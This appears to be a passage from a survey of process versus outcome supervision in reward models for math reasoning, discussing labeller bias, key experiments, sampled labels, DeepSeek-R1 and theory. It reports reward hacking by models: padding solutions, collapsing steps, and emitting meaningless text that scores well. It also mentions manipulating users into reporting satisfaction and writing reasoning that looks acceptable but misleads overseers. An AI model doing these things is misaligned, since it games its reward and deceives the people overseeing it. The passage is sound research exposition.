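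Peer review is a closer parallel to step labeling than surgery is, because reviewers also judge a chain of reasoning. Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which each reviewer received one of two invented manuscripts, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other a null result. Reviewers were more willing to recommend the positive one.

The nearest direct evidence on solutions comes from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), in which 195 American adults graded solutions to grade-school problems from 0 to 3. A grade counted as accurate if a flawless solution got 3 or a flawed one got less. People were accurate on 80.3% of flawed solutions with wrong answers and 74.5% of those with right answers. The gap is consistent with right answers hiding bad reasoning, but the two groups also had different kinds of flaws. The solutions with right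 answers had shuffled or missing steps, missing premises or circular arguments, while those with wrong answers had ordinary mistakes such as bad arithmetic. Graders did little better than chance when a step was missing, which may be hard to notice whatever the answer is. They graded whole solutions, so the study does not show where they would have placed an error.

The gap was larger for language models, which detected at least 97% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but at best 83% of those with right ones. To test the cause, the team took four open models and replaced the internal activity produced by a correct answer with that produced by an incorrect one, and many of the verdicts flipped. Researchers can't make this swap in human graders, but they can change what the graders see.

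Some datasets, such as ProcessBench and LSR-Ben, also use the final answer as a filter, discarding a solution if its answer is wrong but the annotators found no error. This is reasonable because the annotators must have missed an error, and it removed under 1% of solutions in ProcessBench. The filter doesn't catch annotators who mark a sound step as wrong in a solution with a right answer, since such a solution could still contain a wrong step.

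### A test with one step per person

A cleaner test would keep the steps fixed and change the ending. Researchers could take the first two steps of the egg solution and have a model continue them twice, once to £54 and once to £56. They could do the same with a flawed opening, where one continuation changes 172 to 162 without comment and reaches the right answer. Any difference in how people label the shared steps would then have to come from the ending.

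Three groups of labelers would separate the possible influences:

- One group labels every step with the whole solution and the correct answer in view.
- Another labels every step in order, without seeing later steps or the correct answer.
- In the last group, each person labels a single step and sees only the problem and the steps before it.

The last group follows the design of the Pearson study, in which different people scored different traits. A difference between the first two groups would suggest that knowing the later steps affects how people label the earlier ones. If the last two groups differed, that would suggest that people's earlier labels affect their later ones, although the labelers' severity would have to be estimated separately. All three groups would need the same rule for inherited errors, such as assuming that the earlier steps are right.

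If labelers gave negative labels to 10% of sound steps followed by a right answer and 15% of those followed by a wrong one, the researchers would need about 700 independent labels per version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer labelers by asking each one to judge the same opening twice, a week apart, with different endings. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a study that measured outcome bias in decisions this way. Labelers might remember their first answer, though, which would hide some of the effect.

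Using a different person for each step would be too expensive for routine work. Each person has to read all the steps up to the one they label, so labeling a six-step solution means reading 21 steps in total, and a ten-step solution means reading 55. Hiding the answer costs much less, but it does little on easy problems, where labelers can work the answer out. On harder problems, a developer could have people label the steps first, then show them the answer and let them revise, keeping both sets of labels. The revisions would show which mistakes people find only after seeing the answer, and which correct steps they start to doubt.

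## Does step-level supervision beat judging the final answer?

Experts take a long time to label the steps of a hard proof, while a program can check the final answer to many math problems with almost no effort. Step labels are therefore worth collecting only if they lead to more right answers or sounder reasoning. The two best-known early experiments produced conflicting results on whether step labels lead to more right answers. Since 2025, developers have trained many reasoning models without them.

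### Two kinds of reward model

An outcome reward model reads a problem and a finished solution and gives one score, r, its estimate of the probability that the final answer is correct. Training compares r with a label c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and reduces

loss = −[c log r + (1 − c) log(1 − r)].

A process reward model gives a score rₜ after each step t, based on the problem and the solution so far. Its loss sums the same expression over all labelled steps. To compare whole solutions, developers combine the step scores, usually by taking the product r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T or the minimum. The product estimates the probability that every step is correct, but it slightly favours short solutions. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.90 for five steps and 0.82 for ten, while the minimum is 0.98 for both.

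Suppose 16 of the 64 pupils in a year group cycle to school, and a model has to give this as a fraction in its lowest terms:

> 1. The fraction is 16/64.
> 2. Cancelling the 6s leaves 1/4.
> 3. So a quarter of the pupils cycle.

The answer is right, but step 2 is nonsense. The same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. With invented scores, a good process reward model might compare this solution with a sound one as follows:

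| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the 6s | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Divides both numbers by 16 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Both solutions have an outcome label of 1, so outcome training raises the score of both. To learn that cancelling digits is a mistake, an outcome reward model must be trained on other problems where cancelling leads to a wrong answer.

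### A first comparison on school arithmetic

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K's grade-school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They measured final-answer error on 1,319 test problems, and also reasoning error, the share of solutions with right answers in which people found at least one wrong step. In one such solution, the model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" but still got the correct number of face masks.

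The most outcome-based method had a 70-billion-parameter model attempt the problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the process. The main alternative trained the model to imitate solutions written by people, which Uesato and colleagues count as process supervision. Each trained model then produced 96 solutions per test problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected the final answer.

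| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Process supervision had little effect on final answers but greatly reduced reasoning errors. Most of that reduction came from imitating human solutions rather than from human judgements of the model's steps. Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the step labels. They differ by about nine test problems in final-answer error and by about two of the 200 solutions per model that people checked for reasoning errors. When the team used the reward models for further training, the outcome version did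 slightly better on both final-answer error (12.7% against 12.9%) and reasoning error (3.4% against 3.8%).

The outcome reward model may have done so well because it had learned to check steps. Its predictions after each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to math, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into saying they are satisfied.

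### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* found a clear advantage for step labels. OpenAI trained a process reward model based on GPT-4 on PRM800K, the human step labels described in the previous section, and tested it on 500 competition problems. For each problem, another model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. Its choice had the right answer for 78.2% of problems when a solution's score was the product of its step scores, and 77.6% when it was the lowest step score. An outcome reward model was only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions.

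The result held on 234 questions from newer exams in math, physics and chemistry. With 100 solutions per question, the process reward model picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

This wasn't a fair comparison of the labels, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times as large, while the process model's consisted mostly of wrong solutions that had fooled earlier versions of it. The team therefore ran a controlled test with smaller models. They took up to 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

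- The large process reward model labelled each step, up to the first mistake.
- The same model gave each solution one label, "correct" only if it accepted every step.
- A program checked the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, and the second method beat the third. The first two methods used the same judge, so the gap between them shows the value of knowing where the mistake is. The gap between the second and third shows the harm done by solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. In the translation experiments described earlier, by contrast, removing error locations made little difference.

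### Why the two experiments disagree

Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of data. Uesato's process reward model learned from 1,560 labelled solutions, and PRM800K has about 48 times as many. In the controlled test, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which is consistent with Uesato's result.

Problem difficulty probably matters too. If a model gets 90% of its solutions wrong, an outcome label carries 0.47 bits on average, like the sentence labels for the Suez answer. If each solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be at any of them, marking its location adds another 3.0 bits on average. On easy problems, most solutions are right and have no mistake to locate.

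The OpenAI experiment also tested only the selection of solutions. The team did not train the model that wrote them, so the results don't show whether a model can learn to exploit a process reward model.

### Step labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labelers with a sampling procedure. A language model continues a partial solution several times, and a program checks each final answer. A "hard" label marks the last step of the partial solution as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that do.

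These labels measure the chance of success from a given step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. In the egg problem from the previous section, a model subtracted 18 from 180 and got 172. If one of eight continuations corrects the slip, the step gets a hard label of "correct" and a soft label of 0.125. The fraction example is worse, because every continuation can keep 1/4 as its answer, so both kinds of label would count cancelling the 6s as correct. Conversely, a sound step in a very hard problem can be labelled incorrect if none of the continuations reaches the right answer.

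With four continuations sampled per step, hard labels matched human labels on 86% of 160 steps from grade-school problems. If the errors were independent, about 40% of six-step solutions would have entirely correct labels. Sampling more continuations made hard labels less accurate, because a hard label marks a step as good if any continuation from it reaches the right answer. If each continuation from a bad step has a 5% chance of doing so, the hard label will be wrong 19% of the time with four continuations and 34% with eight.

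The labels were still good enough to improve results on MATH. When reward models chose among 256 solutions from a Llama 2 model, the process version found a right answer for 44.5% of problems, the outcome version for 40.4%, and a majority vote for 39.4%. The team also used the reward models to train Mistral-7B, a small open model:

| Reward used in training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 28.6% |
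| Outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Process reward model, rewarding every step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step rewards therefore helped in training too, although the team compared them with a learned outcome reward model rather than a direct check of the answer. The reward models became less useful as the language model improved. After training with step rewards, majority voting solved 42.3% of the MATH problems, while choosing answers with the process reward model solved 41.1%.

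### Sampled, model-written and human labels

Wang and colleagues also reported that their sampled labels produced a better reward model for MATH than PRM800K's human labels. Their dataset was four times as large, and the human labels were for GPT-4's solutions, which differed from those of the models they tested. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that which kind of label works better depends on what the reward model has to do.

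Zhang and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models, trained four reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter model, each on a different set of step labels. In one test, each reward model picked the best of eight solutions to problems from seven benchmarks. In the other, it looked for the first error in each ProcessBench solution or marked the solution as correct. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on incorrect solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

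| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampled continuations (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model judging each step (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels was clearly best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data used for Qwen's sampled labels. Training on a language model's judgements also worked better than training on sampled labels for finding errors, in a comparison that used the same solutions (second and third rows). The choice of labels made little difference to picking right answers, and a simple majority vote, at 66.2%, did better than all four reward models.

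When only the final answer counts, a reward model gets no credit for rejecting solutions like the one with the cancelled 6s, even though it was trained to catch such errors. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. Averaged over its four problem sets, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels.

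The Qwen team improved the sampled labels by keeping a solution only if sampling and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, yet the resulting reward model found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.9 for an outcome reward model of the same size. The two were almost level at picking right answers, at 69.3% and 68.9%. These step scores would therefore help a developer who needs to know where the reasoning fails much more than one who only wants right answers.

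### DeepSeek-R1 and checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that a model's reasoning can improve without any judgement of its individual steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers, such as math problems with a definite result and programming tasks with tests. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers. No one wrote example solutions for the model to imitate. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American math contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its solutions became longer, with more checking and more changes of approach.

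The training algorithm standardises rewards within a group of attempts, as in the Suez example earlier. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem. If four are right and each earns 1, every token in a right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. The credit-assignment problem and its remedy, training on many attempts, are the same as in that example.

DeepSeek's team avoided both kinds of learned reward model for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such rewards during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models also takes computing power and complicates the work. The team had tried step rewards early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they gave up on them partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

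The first two objections also apply to learned outcome rewards, so they are reasons to prefer a fixed check to a learned judge. They don't show that judging steps is worse than judging answers, although fixed checks are much easier to write for final answers than for steps. The objections about defining and judging steps are specific to process supervision, and they match the difficulties human labelers have had.

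Answer checks also took over much of reasoning training for practical reasons. They need no labelers, they work on problems that few people could mark, and they let the model find methods its developers didn't think of. But the model must sometimes succeed to learn from them. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts will include a right answer only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, all the attempts get the same answer reward, so the model learns nothing from it about how to solve the problem.

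R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team began with thousands of more readable examples and added a reward for using one language. That reward slightly reduced performance, and it applied to the reasoning process but not to whether the reasoning was correct.

### How models exploit step rewards

How developers combine step scores matters more in training than in selection, because a model in training can change how it divides its work into steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the process reward as a sum over steps. If every acceptable step earns 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5, and adding five harmless restatements of the problem doubles the reward. Using the lowest step score instead of the sum removes this incentive.

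*Stop Summation* (2025), which argues for the minimum, still reports training failures. One method of calculating advantages penalised solutions with more steps, so the model learned to write everything as a single step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to check. In another case, the model wrote meaningless text with no real steps, and the reward model gave it high scores. Adding a reward for checked answers helped, but when the researchers doubled the weight of the step rewards in this mixture, training collapsed after 365 updates.

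Many developers now try to combine step-level feedback with a check of the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) frames the problem as adding step-level feedback without losing the reliability of the answer check. In the fraction example, the ideal combination would reward 1/4 only when the steps are sound, but a mistaken step judge could deny the reward to an unusual but valid solution.

### Can outcomes be enough in theory?

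Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that any advantage of step labels probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms, because outcome data can contain nearly as much of the necessary information. They assume that a solution's total reward is the sum of rewards for its H steps, and that the learner sees only the totals. Their procedure has four stages:

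1. Split the solutions into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the step-reward function whose sums come closest to the observed totals.
3. Use that function to fill in step rewards for the second half.
4. Run any learning algorithm that requires step rewards.

Suppose a solution can start with method A or B and finish with C or D. A followed by C earns 2 points, A followed by D earns 1, and B followed by C earns 1. B must therefore be one point worse than A, and D one point worse than C. The learner can predict that B followed by D earns 0, even though it has never seen that combination and nobody has labelled the individual steps.

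Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating how much reward a given policy will earn is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n).

A policy is a way of choosing steps, such as a trained language model. Here n is the number of solutions, and |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, one of which must be the true one. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the policy takes a given step in a given situation and how often that pair appears in the data. If solutions double in length and nothing else changes, the same guarantee requires eight times as many solutions.

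The advance is that C measures how well the data covers individual steps, while a simpler analysis would require the data to cover whole solutions. For example, if solutions have ten steps with two options each, chosen at random in the data, each option appears in half the solutions. C is then 2 for a policy that always makes the same ten choices, even though that exact sequence appears in only one of every 1,024 solutions on average.

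This advantage may not apply to language models, where the situation at each step includes all the text so far. Data that covers the last step in its situation must therefore cover the entire solution, which raises C in the example to 1,024. The usual guarantees for step labels depend on the same C, so outcome data isn't necessarily much worse than step labels, but both guarantees are weak.

The theorem also concerns only earning reward, not whether the reasoning is valid. If the total reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, cancelling the 6s earns all of it. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that a learner who sees only outcomes can detect a bad step only through its effect on them. No amount of outcome data will therefore reveal a kind of bad step that never changes the answer.

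The theorem and the controlled OpenAI test are compatible. Under the theorem, outcome supervision may need more data than step-level supervision, by a factor that grows with the length of the solution, and the OpenAI team compared the methods on limited data.

A second result applies to developers who can check answers and sample continuations. Jia and colleagues prove that a step's advantage, meaning how much the step changes the expected outcome under some policy, can serve as an optimal step reward. If the chance of solving the egg problem falls from 80% before the subtraction to 10% after the model writes 172, that step's reward is −0.7. Using the chance of success itself as the reward, which Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate, can give worse results. The padding problem suggests why, since each harmless repetition at a point where the chance is 90% would earn another 0.9, even though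 its advantage is zero.

### Reward models that reason first

By 2026 many process reward models wrote out an analysis before judging a step, as *R-PRM* (2025) had proposed. The Qwen team's tests had already suggested that this would help. An early OpenAI reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when simply prompted to find errors, well above the team's best trained reward model.

According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most reward models that reason before judging still learn from human step labels or a stronger model's judgements. The paper's method instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to judge solutions, with labels only for whole solutions. The paper finds that the model learns to check individual steps as a by-product, which resembles what Uesato and colleagues noticed in their outcome reward model.

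Earlier attempts to get step scores from outcome labels were less successful at locating errors. One approach, which *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) calls implicit process reward, trains an outcome reward model and calculates each step's score from probability ratios. Two reward models of this kind scored only about 31 on ProcessBench in the Qwen team's tests.

Training on outcomes alone seems to work less well for judging which of two chat responses is better. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a reward model that writes a rubric, judges the responses on each criterion, and then chooses one. Supervising the rubric and the separate judgements, as well as the choice, made the model's preferences more consistent across tests. Math may differ because a wrong answer implies a faulty step, which gives a judge something definite to find. A chat response can be better for many reasons,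 so a judge can choose the better response for a mistaken reason.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines a few step labels with many outcome labels. It models whether each step breaks a sound line of reasoning or repairs a broken one. The model learns to recognize breaks from the step labels, and the outcome labels constrain where the solution ends up. The paper reports better results than comparable process reward models in both selection and reinforcement learning. The approach also suits solutions that recover from a mistake, which can't be described by labels that stop at the first error.

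### Agents and tasks without checkable answers

Step rewards are attractive for agents because a task may take dozens of actions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. But it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. For example, an agent that opens the wrong file may learn something useful from it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers have to estimate the value of such actions from the eventual outcome, so step rewards for agents often depend on outcome supervision.

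The same paper proposes checking steps with a program instead of a learned judge. Each operation has declared input and output types, and the program checks that each step matches them. If an operation should return a date, for example, the program can reject a name. This method needs no step labels and is hard to fool about the properties it checks, but a check of type alone would accept a wrong answer of the right type, such as 1896 instead of 1869 for the year the Suez Canal opened.

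Writing and open-ended advice often have no reliable outcome check either. The DeepSeek team considered this an unsolved problem for large-scale reinforcement learning. In the last stage of training R1, they used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead the model to exploit the reward model. Rubric-based rewards are one response, and *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) ties each criterion to the reasoning step it concerns.

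Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Later results support their advice on outcome feedback better than their advice on process feedback. Where nobody can check the outcome, people may not be able to judge the steps reliably either, and a model can learn to exploit a learned judge of steps like any other learned judge. Process feedback may still be safer, because someone who approves each action separately doesn't reward a harmful action just because it led to a good result. However, rewarding the visible reasoning can make it less informative to overseers, since a model may learn to write steps that look acceptable regardless of how it reached its answer.

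### Where people still label steps

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides step labels into human, automatic and semi-automatic labels. Semi-automatic methods use a machine to expand a small hand-checked set. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says the central challenge for process reward models is getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation. Human labels are now often a small, trusted part of a larger dataset, or are used to check labels from another source. Wang and colleagues, for example, labelled 160 steps by hand for such a check.

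Human labels are also still important in tests, including ProcessBench, Hard2Verify and the agent datasets described in the previous section. Some tests need less human work. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) explains that, for PRMBench, a language model altered solutions to introduce particular types of error, and people then verified the results. In contrast, the 521 ProcessBench solutions with right answers and wrong steps contain errors that models made on their own. A test based on final answers would have counted all 521 solutions as successes.
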